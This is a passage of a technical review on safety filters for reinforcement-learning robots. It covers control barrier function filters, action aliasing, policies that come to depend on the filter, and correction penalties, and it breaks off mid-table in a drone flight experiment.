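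The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists and that the filter, the robot's dynamics and the reward do not change over time. It also assumes that rewards are bounded and that every training episode starts inside the largest safe set. Under these assumptions, the robot stays safe throughout training, whichever algorithm trains it. An algorithm guaranteed to converge in ordinary environments of this kind also converges in the filtered one, provided its other conditions, such as sufficient exploration, still hold. If a policy comes within ε of the best possible return in the filtered environment, the same policy, run through the same filter, comes within ε of the best return that any safe policy can achieve.

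The last part follows from the equation for the best achievable return V from a state:

V(s) = max over actions of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }

Here r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. On the bare robot, the maximum covers only the safe actions. In the filtered environment it covers all proposals, but the actions executed are still exactly the safe ones, because the filter executes only safe actions and leaves safe proposals unchanged. The two equations are therefore identical, and they have a single solution because γ is less than one. The argument holds whichever safe action replaces an unsafe proposal, so a filter that switches to braking can also be perfect in this sense.

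The requirement on starting states also rules out states where the gripper has not yet touched the wall but is moving too fast to stop before hitting it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues deal with this by drawing starting states at random and discarding those from which their filter's optimization has no solution.

The theorem does not cover a policy trained without the filter. Suppose the gripper must draw a diagonal line, so its speeds towards the wall and along it must be equal. The best unfiltered action is 0.5 m/s in both directions. A filter added after training cuts the speed towards the wall to 0.2 m/s and leaves the other at 0.5 m/s, which takes the gripper off the line. The best safe action is 0.2 m/s in both directions, and a policy trained in the filtered environment can learn to propose it. Gros and colleagues make this point about Q-learning and recommend choosing the safe action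 with the highest Q instead of the one nearest to the unfiltered optimum. *FAITH* (2026) states more generally that the smallest change to an action is not the one that least harms performance on the task.

### Is a CBF filter least-restrictive?

A perfect filter leaves every safe approach alone, but a CBF filter usually doesn't. Oh and colleagues describe CBF filters as smoothly slowing any approach to the boundary. Suppose the gripper is 10 cm from the wall and can change velocity instantly. A proposal of 0.5 m/s for one 0.02-second step leaves it 9 cm away, where it can still stop. A perfect filter would pass this proposal, and anything up to 5 m/s, while the CBF filter with α = 2 cuts it to 0.2 m/s. The two filters agree in this example only if α is 50 per second, the inverse of the time step. If the gripper can brake at no more than 1 m/s², the highest speed from which it can stop within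 10 cm is about 0.45 m/s, still more than twice what the CBF filter allows.

A weaker result still holds for the CBF filter, which executes only actions that satisfy the barrier condition and leaves an action unchanged if it already does. If such an action is always available, the same proof shows that the best policy in the CBF-filtered environment performs as well as the best policy among those that always satisfy the condition. The robot loses whatever it could have gained by approaching its limits faster, which is nothing if the task takes place far from any obstacle. With α = 2, moving the gripper from 10 cm to 1 cm from the wall takes at least 1.15 seconds under any policy, compared with 0.18 seconds at 0.5 m/s. With α = 5, it takes at least 0.46 seconds.

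Oh and colleagues recommend training and deploying with the most permissive filter available. For a CBF filter this favours a large α. On a real robot, however, α has to stay below the rate at which the lower-level controller corrects velocity errors. The theorem also assumes that the filter correctly identifies which actions are safe, an assumption that fails when the filter's model of the robot is wrong.

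For imperfect filters, Oh and colleagues report experiments but no bound on the loss. They used SAC to train a simulated two-wheel-drive car from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark on two tasks, reaching a goal among four pillars inside a square wall and driving quickly around a circle without crossing the wall. They tested two filters, both of which used a fallback policy and a safety estimate learned by reinforcement learning rather than a CBF. Both discarded the proposed action when they intervened. The value-based filter used the learned estimate directly, while the rollout-based filter simulated up to 100 steps of the fallback policy to check that the car could come to a stop.

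Across five runs per task, the car never violated a constraint during training with the rollout-based filter. The value-based filter allowed some violations because of errors in its learned estimate, but fewer than ordinary SAC or constrained policy optimization, a method that limits expected violations. Final returns matched or exceeded those of both alternatives. On the circle task, the rollout-based filter also led to faster learning and a clearly higher return, probably because driving faster there leads straight into the wall if nothing intervenes. The violation counts exclude any violations during the fallback policy's training, which took two million steps, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 for the task policies.

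### Action aliasing

The theorem concerns the best policy in the filtered environment and doesn't guarantee that a learning algorithm will find it. The main obstacle is action aliasing, in which the filter turns different proposed actions into the same executed action. With the gripper 0.10 m from the wall, proposals of 0.5 m/s and 5 m/s both become 0.2 m/s. They lead to the same next state and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't push the policy to lower its proposal from 5 m/s to 0.5 m/s, or from 0.5 m/s to the safe range.

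In two dimensions, the filter maps all unsafe proposals on a line perpendicular to the boundary to the same executed action. Where two limits meet, even more proposals lead to the same action. If the gripper is 0.10 m from each of two walls in a corner, the filter maps a whole quadrant of proposals, those above 0.2 m/s toward both walls, to 0.2 m/s toward each.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) gives the first formal comparison of how aliasing affects two ways of learning with a filter. The designer can treat the filter as part of the environment, or as the last layer of the policy and pass gradients through it.

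When the filter is part of the environment, aliasing makes part of the critic flat. An accurate critic's estimate may vary with the proposed speed up to 0.2 m/s, but it is constant above that. TD3 trains a deterministic policy, which outputs a single action, by moving that action in the direction that increases Q, and the flat part has no such direction. If the task is to touch a fragile object and the best speed at this distance is 0.05 m/s, a policy that proposes 0.5 m/s gets no signal to slow down, and the gripper keeps moving at 0.2 m/s.

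A stochastic policy is less affected by this, because some of its samples may land in the safe range. With a mean of 0.5 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, about 7% of samples are below 0.2 m/s. If these do better, the policy's mean shifts towards them. But if the mean is 5 m/s, almost every sample falls on the flat part, where all actions are equally good, so their contributions to the update cancel out on average and leave only noise.

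If the best safe speed is the limit, aliasing does not hurt performance while the filter is on, because every proposal above 0.2 m/s gives the best outcome. The policy can then keep proposing dangerous speeds indefinitely, which matters if someone later removes the filter.

Krasowski and colleagues point out that choosing the nearest safe action makes the learner try actions on the boundary of the safe set far more often than those inside it, while replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones spreads exploration evenly. On an inverted pendulum and a simulated drone, replacement methods performed best on average across five learning algorithms, possibly because they explore more broadly.

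### Passing gradients through the filter

Many filters are differentiable, so a program can calculate how the executed action changes when the proposed action changes slightly. For the closed-form CBF filter, the matrix of these derivatives (the Jacobian) during an intervention is

dv/du = I − ∇h ∇hᵀ / ‖∇h‖²

where I is the identity matrix. This matrix removes any change in the direction of ∇h and passes on the rest. For the gripper, a small change in the proposed speed towards the wall has no effect on the executed speed, while a change along the wall passes through in full. The matrix has rank one instead of two, so it is rank-deficient. In the corner, with both limits active, it is zero.

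During training, the policy's gradient passes through this matrix and loses the same component. Researchers call this the zero-gradient problem. The critic is no longer flat, because it is trained only on executed actions, but the policy can't learn from it that a lower speed would be better.

The correct gradient in the missing direction is zero, because a slightly different unsafe proposal produces the same executed action. Gros and colleagues show that leaving the matrix out makes the gradient of a deterministic policy biased in general, and they recommend including it, but the policy can still get stuck even when the gradient is unbiased.

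Markgraf and colleagues illustrate both problems with a simulated drone in one fixed state. They updated a deterministic action 50 times. Without a filter, the action moved to the best safe one. With the filter in the environment, the action never reached the safe range, and filtering it would not have produced the best safe action either. With the filter in the policy, the action improved only in directions parallel to the boundary.

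However, the critic is flat only if it is accurate. A neural network smooths the edge between the slope and the flat part, and the remaining slope can guide the policy back. The zero in the Jacobian, by contrast, comes from the filter's equations, so it appears whenever the filter intervenes. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected aliasing to do more harm when gradients pass through the filter.

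### Filter in the environment or in the policy

Their theory first establishes two equivalences. Both arrangements have the same best achievable return, because the sequence from state to proposal to executed action to outcome is the same, and only the place where the filter is counted differs. For some algorithms, the training itself is also identical. This holds for stochastic policies whose critic estimates only the value of a state and whose advantages come from generalized advantage estimation, a weighted sum of terms of the form

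r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The action does not appear in this expression. Both arrangements use the probability of the proposed action, so every update is the same if the networks start with the same parameters. The proof covers A2C, an on-policy actor-critic method, but not PPO's clipped updates.

The experiments used TD3 and A2C on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilizing a drone that moves in a vertical plane, steering a point robot past three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. None of the filters was a CBF. For the pendulum, drone and building, the filter predicted which states the system could reach and kept them within limits. For the point robot, it used a set of collision-free accelerations. Every filter chose the nearest safe action.

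Markgraf and colleagues also compared remedies. With the filter in the environment, they penalized the square of the correction, which restores the missing slope. In the wall example, the penalty is 0.09 times the penalty weight for a proposal of 0.5 m/s and 23 times the weight for 5 m/s.

When the filter is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward does not fix the problem with the Jacobian, so the researchers tried two changes to the policy's training objective. The first, the distance loss, adds the squared correction directly to the objective. It reflects only the current step and has no effect once the proposed action reaches the boundary of the safe range. The second, which they introduced, is the penalty critic, a second network that estimates the sum of future penalties for a proposed action. Because it accounts for later interventions, it can push proposals into the interior of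 the safe range.

The table shows the average return for TD3, where values closer to zero are better. Figures for the remedies are the best results from four penalty weights, so they somewhat overstate how well the remedies perform.

| Task | Filter in environment | With reward penalty | Filter in policy | With distance loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
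| Drone | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Point robot | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, passing gradients through the filter did much worse on three of the four tasks, because several training runs never converged. Both remedies fixed most of this. The penalty critic was better where safe actions also helped with the task, as in balancing. The distance loss was better for the point robot, whose fastest route runs along the edge of the allowed region. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 20 for the point robot, so the smaller gaps in the table mean little. In statistical tests, at least one of the two repaired versions matched or beat the reward penalty on every task.

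For A2C, the two arrangements gave the same results, as the proof predicts, but aliasing could still badly hurt performance. On the pendulum, A2C without a penalty had an average return of −177, and the filter intervened about 170 times per episode. The best reward penalty raised the return to −25, and a distance loss on the policy's average action raised it to −7. On the point robot, where unmodified A2C did well with a return of −19, every remedy made the result slightly worse. The section on penalties discusses how to choose the weight.

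Differentiating through the filter slowed training. Compared with keeping the filter in the environment, 10,000 training steps of TD3 took 3.6 times as long for the point robot, 6 times as long for the pendulum, and about 12 times as long for the drone and the building. Most of the added time came from a general-purpose solver that calculates the derivatives of an optimization problem, and the slowdown grew with the complexity of the constraints. A filter with a closed-form solution doesn't need such a solver.

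### A differentiable shield for a four-legged robot

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) use a closed form of this kind with PPO on a simulated Unitree Go2. A barrier function for an imminent fall is hard to write down, so they train a network to predict whether the robot will stay upright over the next few steps. The training objective includes a term, modelled on the barrier condition, that discourages rapid drops in predicted safety in safe states. They combine the predictions of five such networks, giving more weight to the pessimistic ones.

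The shield linearizes the prediction around the proposed action, which gives a single constraint a·v ≥ c. Its correction resembles that of the CBF filter:

v = u + max(0, c − a·u) a / (‖a‖² + σ²/λ)

Here σ measures how much the five networks disagree, and λ is a constant. When the networks disagree, the shield corrects less and may leave the constraint partly violated. The shield is therefore a learned safeguard without a formal guarantee.

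During training, the program stores both the proposed and the executed action. Frequent interventions create a mismatch between the actions used to update the policy and those the robot executes, and large corrections make the linearization less accurate. To reduce both problems, Ju and colleagues add an anticipation loss, which is the squared distance between the policy's average action and the executed action. They pass its gradient through the shield. In the wall example, this would pull a proposed 5 m/s back towards 0.2 m/s and leave the motion along the wall unchanged. The loss works much like the distance loss of Markgraf and colleagues, so it should share its limit: it can bring proposals to the boundary but would do little to move them further inside.

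Ju and colleagues tested the trained policies under random action noise and sudden pushes, on flat and uneven ground. Ordinary PPO with domain randomization failed most often, and its success rate dropped sharply even with low action noise. PPO with a shield based on a learned CBF did better, and the new method did best. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best balance, while a 50-step horizon made the shield too conservative and could lower the success rate.

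All of this took place in simulation. The main comparison changes the safety predictor, the shield and the training loss together, so it supports the combination as a way to keep a walking robot upright but doesn't show how much of the gain comes from passing gradients through the shield.

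## How policies come to depend on the filter

A policy that relies on the filter to correct its proposed actions may break safety limits or fail at its task when it runs without the filter. To test for this dependence, researchers run the trained policy with and without the filter and compare safety and task success. They need both measures because a robot can reach its goal while breaking a limit most of the way.

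A policy trained without a filter should go through the same two runs as a control, since a filter can help or hinder any policy. Comparing separately trained policies measures what the filter contributes to training, not whether a finished policy depends on it. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, make this kind of comparison by training a second set of policies without their filter, and *FAITH* compares its humanoid controller with a separately trained walking policy.

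### Measuring how much a policy needs its filter

If the filter never corrects a policy during a run, removing it would not change that run. Haroon and colleagues used SAC to train policies that stabilize a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a simulated quadrotor. A backup controller took over whenever a prediction crossed a limit, and each takeover cost the policy a large penalty. The trained policies never triggered the backup controller. But this kind of result holds only for the conditions tested. A cart-pole policy trained with another algorithm triggered the backup on 0.04% of steps at the normal mass, but on 13.91% when the system was 30% lighter.

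For a CBF filter, the size of the corrections is more informative than their number. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, measure how far a proposed action u falls short of the barrier condition:

shortfall = max(0, −αh − ∇h·u)

This is the same term that sets the size of the correction in the closed-form filter. For robots that carry out velocities directly and barriers based on distance, they prove that each unfiltered time step Δt satisfies

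h at the next step ≥ (1 − αΔt) h now − Δt × shortfall

The factor 1 − αΔt shrinks the effect of old errors, so they do not accumulate. If the robot starts in the safe set and the shortfall never exceeds s, then h never falls below −s/α. With α = 2 per second and a shortfall of at most 0.02 m/s, the gripper from the earlier examples would pass its boundary by at most 1 cm. If that boundary were 2 cm in front of the wall, the gripper would never touch the wall, even without the filter.

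### Missing knowledge, braking and drift

A policy can come to depend on the filter because it never learned where the safety limit is. The filter prevents every collision, so the training data contain no collisions and few of the states just before one. As a result, the reward does not distinguish a wall from open space.

A policy can also use the filter as a brake because that is the quickest way to finish the task. To follow the fastest permitted approach by itself, the policy would have to output exactly the right speed at every distance from the wall. If it proposes a constant 0.5 m/s instead, the filter lowers that to the permitted speed as the robot nears the wall, so the policy doesn't need to be precise.

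The third cause is drift. When the policy proposes actions far above the limit, action aliasing leaves mostly noise in the learning signal. Random updates can then move the proposals even further above the limit without changing the robot's motion or its return.

These causes can all lead to the same crash when the filter is removed, so other experiments are needed to tell them apart. If the policy hasn't learned what to do near a collision, training it on the filter's outputs in those states should improve its unfiltered behaviour. If the policy uses the filter as a brake, the robot should travel along the filter's safety limit and finish sooner than one that slows down by itself. If the policy is drifting, its proposed actions should keep changing after the return has levelled off, and a small penalty on corrections should reverse the drift while barely reducing the filtered return.

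### Spacecraft docking with four filters

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, ran the largest early study of filter dependence. They trained 880 agents, ten random seeds for each of 88 set-ups, and tested each agent over 100 episodes after training. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a simulated spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft started at rest 100 to 150 m from its target and had to arrive at less than 0.2 m/s. The filter enforced a speed limit that was about 0.4 m/s at 100 m and fell as the spacecraft approached.

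There were five training configurations:

- no filter and no penalty
- no filter, with a penalty for breaking a limit
- a filter without a penalty
- a filter with a penalty for each intervention
- a filter without a penalty, with the executed action stored for learning

Two of the four filters switched to a backup controller, and the other two were CBF filters. In each pair, one filter defined the safe set with a formula, and the other simulated the backup controller to check whether it could still keep the spacecraft safe.

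The table shows results for PPO agents trained with a filter. Each arrow runs from the success rate with the filter to the rate without it. The "over limit" columns give the share of unfiltered steps on which the spacecraft broke a limit.

| Task | Filter and safe set | Success, no penalty | Over limit | Success, with penalty | Over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D | Backup switch, formula | 85% → 83% | 67% | 88% → 89% | 0.2% |
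| 2D | Backup switch, simulation | 92% → 34% | 84% | 73% → 46% | 36% |
| 2D | CBF, formula | 96% → 23% | 92% | 93% → 80% | 39% |
| 2D | CBF, simulation | 96% → 19% | 93% | 95% → 77% | 43% |
| 3D | Backup switch, formula | 60% → 55% | 71% | 94% → 93% | 0.2% |
| 3D | Backup switch, simulation | 50% → 44% | 71% | 89% → 92% | 0.2% |
| 3D | CBF, formula | 68% → 54% | 82% | 89% → 89% | 0.9% |

The best-known result from this study, the fall in success from 92% to 34%, comes from a backup switch, not a CBF filter. The CBF filters led to even larger falls in 2D when there was no penalty. A penalty prevented most of the loss of success, but the 2D agents trained with a CBF filter still broke the speed limit on about 40% of steps once the filter was off. Success alone is most misleading in the first row, where agents trained without a penalty docked almost as often with the filter off as with it on,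 but broke the speed limit two thirds of the time.

In 3D, the penalty largely removed the dependence on the filter. With the simulated backup switch, the penalized agents triggered the filter about once in a thousand episodes, so removing it could hardly affect them. The corresponding 2D agents still triggered it 108 times per episode. The penalty was 0.001 per intervention, compared with a reward of 1 for docking. Hamilton and colleagues did not test other penalty sizes.

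The 2D results with the formula-based CBF filter fit the braking explanation well. Agents trained without a penalty docked in an average of 327 steps, and the filter corrected their actions in 288 of them. Agents trained without a filter but with a penalty for speeding took 771 steps. Flying at the speed limit therefore more than halved the docking time, and discounting made earlier docking worth more. Drift may also have added to the dependence, but the published averages are not enough to separate its effect from that of braking.

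The controls also show that, despite the fall from 92% to 34%, training with the filter had not made the agents worse at flying alone. Ordinary PPO agents, trained with neither filter nor penalty, docked in 27% of episodes on their own and in 73% with the same backup switch. Neither kind of training had taught the agents the speed limit. Agents trained without a filter but with a penalty for speeding docked in 93% of episodes without the filter and 91% with it.

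On the pendulum, PPO agents trained with the filter balanced perfectly with and without it, because good balancing keeps the pendulum far from its limit and the filter had nothing to correct. The exception was the agents trained on stored executed actions, whose average unfiltered episode ended after 65 of 200 steps. In docking, agents trained this way hardly ever succeeded, even with the filter on. In 2D docking, the formula-based filters' average corrections to their actions were more than ten times as large as for the other filter-trained agents. One would expect such runaway proposals when PPO learns from actions it did not sample.

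In 3D, the CBF filter with a simulated safe set intervened on almost every step, and agents trained with it docked in 3% of episodes. Agents trained with a speeding penalty and no filter docked in 80% of episodes without this filter and 3% with it added, so the filter itself was preventing them from docking.

### Random seeds and learning algorithms

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that the random seed partly determines whether an agent becomes dependent. They cite large standard deviations in success, such as 0.47 around an average of 0.34. But any set of yes-or-no outcomes with that average has a standard deviation of 0.47, whether the failures come from a few bad agents or are spread evenly over all of them. The repeated controls are better evidence that chance matters. In 2D docking, the four reported success averages for agents trained and tested without any filter or penalty range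 from 20% to 47%. Differences of this size between training methods or filter types could therefore be chance. The comparison with and without the filter is more reliable because it uses the same agents both times.

The study also found dependence more often with on-policy PPO than with off-policy SAC. A filter that steers PPO towards success also improves the data it learns from. SAC gives extra value to actions it has rarely tried, and a filter prevents it from learning what the unsafe ones do. However, SAC agents docked in at most 6% of 2D episodes in any configuration, partly because the reward had been designed for PPO, so their success rate could not fall much. Their safety did deteriorate, and those trained with the formula-based CBF filter and a penalty broke the limit on about two thirds of their unfiltered steps.

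### Blocked actions in a game of Snake

A filter can also keep a policy from learning a limit when there are only a few discrete actions. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of the game Snake. At each crossing, their shield calculated the risk of a collision in the near future and blocked directions that were too dangerous. The agent never tried a blocked direction, so it received no negative reward for choosing one, and its estimate of that direction's value remained a guess.

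Agents that received no feedback about blocked actions did not learn the safety constraints. The next experiment used an informed shield, which gave the agent a reward of −100 for every action it blocked. The table shows wins in 1,000 games for agents rewarded for cutting off their opponent, which is a risky way to play.

| Training | Wins with shield | Wins without shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 913 | 870 |
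| Shield, no feedback | 906 | 698 |
| Informed shield, strict | 919 | 776 |
| Informed shield, permissive | 925 | 741 |

The agent trained without a shield had 43 fewer wins when tested without one than with one, and the agent trained with a shield but no feedback had 208 fewer. Feedback reduced this drop but did not eliminate it. Könighofer and colleagues suspect that the feedback penalty was harder to learn from than a real crash, because it applied to moves that might lead to a collision, but only several steps later. They conclude that an agent trained with a shield still needs it after training.

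### Separating the causes with a CBF filter

The strongest recent evidence comes from a simulation in which Gadipudi and colleagues trained three disc-shaped robots to cross a 10 m square arena with four round obstacles. The policy controlled each robot's acceleration and sensed only what was within 3 m, while a central CBF filter used the positions of all the robots to correct their actions. When the filter was removed, policies trained with SAC still reached every goal but collided in 98.3% of episodes. Because SAC is an off-policy algorithm, this result shows that off-policy training does not by itself prevent dependence on the filter.

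The researchers then replaced SAC with implicit Q-learning, which learns only from executed actions. It estimates how good the recorded actions were and trains the policy to imitate the better ones, so it never relies on the critic's estimate for an unsafe proposal. Collisions fell to 8.0%, which suggests that most of SAC's failure came from overvaluing unsafe proposals because of action aliasing. However, the new method also gave extra weight to steps the filter had corrected, which directly encouraged the policy to imitate the filter and may explain part of the drop.

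Learning from executed actions did not supply the missing near-collision states. With 16 robots and two obstacles in the arena, policies trained this way collided in every episode. To fill the gap, the researchers generated states in which robots were close to obstacles or each other and moving towards them. For each state, they calculated how the filter would correct a simple goal-seeking controller and trained the policy to output the corrected action, so the simulator never had to execute an unsafe one.

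With this extra training, called distillation, neither SAC nor implicit Q-learning had a collision in 300 three-robot episodes. With 16 robots, the collision rates were 13% for SAC and 7% for implicit Q-learning. Missing knowledge was therefore a major cause of the collisions, and supplying it also compensated for most of SAC's faulty values. Distillation lowered the share of goals reached with implicit Q-learning from 99.9% to 93.4%, though the share with the filter itself was only about 95% in these scenes. In 17 of 18 hardware flights with three to five small Crazyflie drones and no filter, every drone reached its goal without contact.

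Gadipudi and colleagues also tried the rewards from CBF-RL, which penalize filter interventions and movement that violates the barrier condition. When run without the filter, a single robot trained this way collided in at most 4% of episodes, but teams of three acceleration-controlled robots collided in 23% to 67%. A training method that works for one robot may therefore fail for several.

### Does dependence matter if the filter always runs?

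Dependence may be harmless for the many engineers who intend to keep the filter on. Oh and colleagues proved that a policy trained and deployed with the same perfect filter can match the best safe policy, whatever actions it proposes before filtering. The Snake results are consistent with this, since all four agents won between 906 and 925 games with the shield on.

Adapting to the filter can also improve performance. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Unitree Go2 robots for a game in which each tries to cross the other's line without falling, leaving the field or causing a collision. They first trained a filter against an opponent that tried to make the robot fail, then trained the playing policy with that filter and kept the filter on afterwards. The policy had the highest win rate in simulation against eight other safe reinforcement learning methods.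 The researchers consider it essential to use the same filter in training and deployment. In a simulated driving task, *FAITH* reports a return of 19.2 when the policy trained through its learned filter and 9.0 when it did not.

These results depend on the filter working, but sometimes no safe action exists. Gadipudi and colleagues let their filter violate the barrier condition slightly when a robot is already moving too fast to satisfy it. The *FAITH* filter is designed for cases with no safe action and chooses the action with the lowest predicted harm. In simulated tests where a push knocked a Unitree G1 humanoid off balance near a protected area, *FAITH* kept the robot out of the area in 85% of episodes, compared with 60% to 85% for CBF filters with a reduced-order model. A filter like Agarwal's instead lets the policy's own action through, so a policy that depends on the filter would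 take control when no safe action exists.

The harm from a filter failure depends on the size of the policy's proposals. Suppose the filter stops working for 0.2 seconds while the gripper is 10 cm from the wall. A policy that proposes 0.2 m/s toward the wall moves the gripper 4 cm, while one that proposes 0.5 m/s drives it into the wall. If the proposals have drifted to 5 m/s, the gripper hits the wall within one control step of 0.02 seconds.

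If a sensor error makes the filter place the wall 5 cm too far away, the filter will let the gripper touch the real wall at 0.1 m/s. A policy that has learned to slow down could prevent this if it has a separate sensor, but not if it relies on the same faulty measurement.

Engineers may also want to remove the filter. For a team of robots, a central filter needs every robot's position and proposed action. In simulations by Gadipudi and colleagues, the filter's computing time grew from 0.3 milliseconds for three robots to 16.9 milliseconds for twenty, which is a third of the time available for each control step. The policy alone took 0.6 milliseconds per robot at every team size and needed no communication.

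## Penalizing the policy when the filter intervenes

A correction penalty counteracts action aliasing by making the reward depend on the proposed action as well as the executed one. In the docking experiments, a small penalty removed most of the policy's dependence on the filter in three dimensions but left much of it in two dimensions. How well a penalty works depends on its formula and its size relative to the task reward.

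### Three penalty formulas

Most penalties follow one of three formulas. With u as the proposed action and v as the executed one, the program subtracts one of these amounts from the reward at each step:

constant: c if v ≠ u, otherwise 0

squared correction: w ‖u − v‖²

shortfall: w max(0, −αh − ∇h·u)

The designer sets the penalty's strength through c or the weight w. The squared correction works with any filter that outputs an action. Calculating the shortfall requires a barrier function but does not require running the filter.

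The table shows the formulas' results when the gripper is 0.10 m from the wall, with α = 2 per second and c = w = 1. Speeds are in m/s.

| Proposed speed | Executed speed | Constant | Squared correction | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 3.24 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 23.04 | 4.8 |

The constant penalty separates safe proposals from unsafe ones but does not rank the unsafe ones. If a policy samples speeds close to 5 m/s, every sample receives the same penalty, so the penalty does not push the policy to slow down. The squared-correction penalty is steep far from the limit and nearly flat close to it. Lowering a proposal from 5 to 4.9 m/s reduces this penalty by 0.95, while lowering it from 0.3 to 0.2 m/s reduces it by only 0.01. It therefore reverses large drift quickly but does little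 to correct small excesses. The shortfall penalty falls by 0.1 in both cases.

A single extreme sample can make the squared correction larger than the policy's total task reward. Yang and colleagues avoid this by combining the shortfall with a correction term that is at most 1 before weighting. All three formulas give zero for any safe proposal, so they don't directly reward a safety margin. A policy can still learn to slow down early, because its critic also counts future penalties.

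*Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (Mohnot, Helten and colleagues, 2026) uses a CBF filter on a Unitree G1 humanoid. When the filter cannot satisfy all its constraints, it may relax a barrier condition by an amount called slack. If the policy pushes harder towards an obstacle, the slack can grow while the correction stays the same, so a correction penalty does not increase. The researchers therefore penalize the largest slack as well. In simulated scenes with spherical obstacles, the correction penalty produced most of the reduction in violations, and the shortfall penalty reduced them further. Adding the slack term made little further difference.

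### Corrections and violations

A designer can also penalize actual violations, such as touching the wall. Without a filter, a gripper moving at 0.5 m/s from 0.10 m away reaches the wall after ten control steps of 0.02 s. A violation penalty applies only at contact, so the critic has to learn that the earlier steps led to it. A correction penalty applies from the first step, but it also penalizes harmless proposals, since a gripper that moves at 0.5 m/s for one step and then brakes may never touch the wall.

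When a reliable filter runs during training, violations don't occur, so a violation penalty is always zero. Only a penalty based on the proposed action can discourage unsafe proposals. In penalty-only training, the robot executes unsafe actions, so both kinds of penalty have an effect, but they must outweigh whatever the robot gains from those actions.

### The drone experiment

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues compared the two kinds of penalty and tested a wide range of weights, in a study first released in October 2024 and published in a journal in January 2025. They used PPO to train policies for the Crazyflie 2.0, a small drone with four rotors. In simulation, the policy set the rotors' thrusts 50 times a second and had to fly a figure eight in five seconds. The reward at each step was exp(−2d²), where d is the distance in metres from the reference position. A perfect flight would score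 250, but the position limits ruled it out because they were 5% smaller than the path. There were also limits on speed, tilt and rotation rate. The filter was a predictive safety filter that predicted 20 steps ahead, not a CBF filter.

The researchers tested three changes to ordinary training: filtering the actions, penalizing the squared correction with a weight of 1, and starting each episode in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan. They trained policies with every combination of these changes, using five random seeds for each, and tested each policy from 100 starting states with the filter on. The penalty reduced violations during training, smoothed the commands and raised the return. Safe starting states also raised the return, and they sped up learning. Filtering brought training violations close to zero. All three changes together gave the highest return, the fastest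 learning and the fewest violations.

The next experiment kept all three changes and varied the penalty weight. For comparison, the researchers trained policies without a filter, with a constant penalty for each step that broke a limit. In the table, numbers after ± are standard deviations, and roughness measures how much successive commands differ when the filter is on.

| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Roughness | Training steps over a limit |
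|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 ± 17.1 | 222.1 ± 13.7 | 16.4 ± 17.0 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.01 | 208.3 ± 15.5 | 229.0 ± 10.1 | 10.0 ± 13.8 | 78.0% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 ± 14.4 | 222.2 ± 10.9 | 4.7 ± 2.9 | 67.0% |
| No filter, violation penalty 1 | 199.1 ± 15.6 | 206.8 ± 14.6 | 3.2 ± 3.0 | 74.5% |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 ± 13.8 | 11.2 ± 15.7 | 9.4 ± 2.9 | 0.23% |
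| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 ± 14.0 | 31.2 ± 44.8 | 7.5 ± 3.3 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 ± 14.0 | 210.7 ± 50.0 | 3.8 ± 3.0 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202.4 ± 13.4 | 202.3 ± 19.1 | 3.0 ± 3.1 | 0.22% |

Adding the filter to an ordinary PPO policy lowered its return from 222.1 to 200.2. Some of that loss was unavoidable, since the limits cut off the ends of the figure eight. The best filter-trained policies reached 214.1, but PPO trained with a violation penalty of 0.1 reached 210.3 when the same filter was added after training. That 2% gap is small next to standard deviations of about 14. The filter had a much larger effect on safety during training, where it cut violations from at least 67% of steps to about 0.2%. The remaining violations occurred because the researchers softened the filter's constraints so that its optimization always had a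 solution. No policy broke a limit in the final tests with the filter on.

With the filter off, policies trained with weights of 0.1 and 1 could barely follow the path, while those trained with 10 and 100 had almost the same average return as before. But the standard deviation for weight 10 rose from 14 to 50, and since no flight can score above 250, some flights must have gone very badly. Weight 100 gave a slightly lower but much more consistent return. Policies from every row broke limits without the filter, although higher penalties of either kind reduced violations.

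Training with the filter took 12 to 15 milliseconds per step, compared with 2 to 3 without it, but the policies needed fewer steps. With a weight of 10, they reached 80% of their final return in a seventh of the steps needed by the fastest-learning policies trained without the filter, and passed a return of 200 with 1.8 times fewer steps. Because each step took about five times as long, passing 200 would still have taken longer in real time. A CBF filter with a closed-form solution would add much less time to each step.

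### Flights on the real drone

For the hardware test, the policies commanded roll and pitch angles, which the drone's own controller followed. They trained in a more realistic simulator with added noise and varied dynamics. The drone then flew two horizontal figure eights in 15 seconds, with a maximum return of 375. Each row covers five flights.

| Training | Return | Roughness | Training steps over a limit |
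|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 263.5 ± 7.7 | 237.3 ± 15.9 | 47.7% |
| No filter, violation penalty 1 | 311.7 ± 4.4 | 143.8 ± 5.0 | 14.3% |
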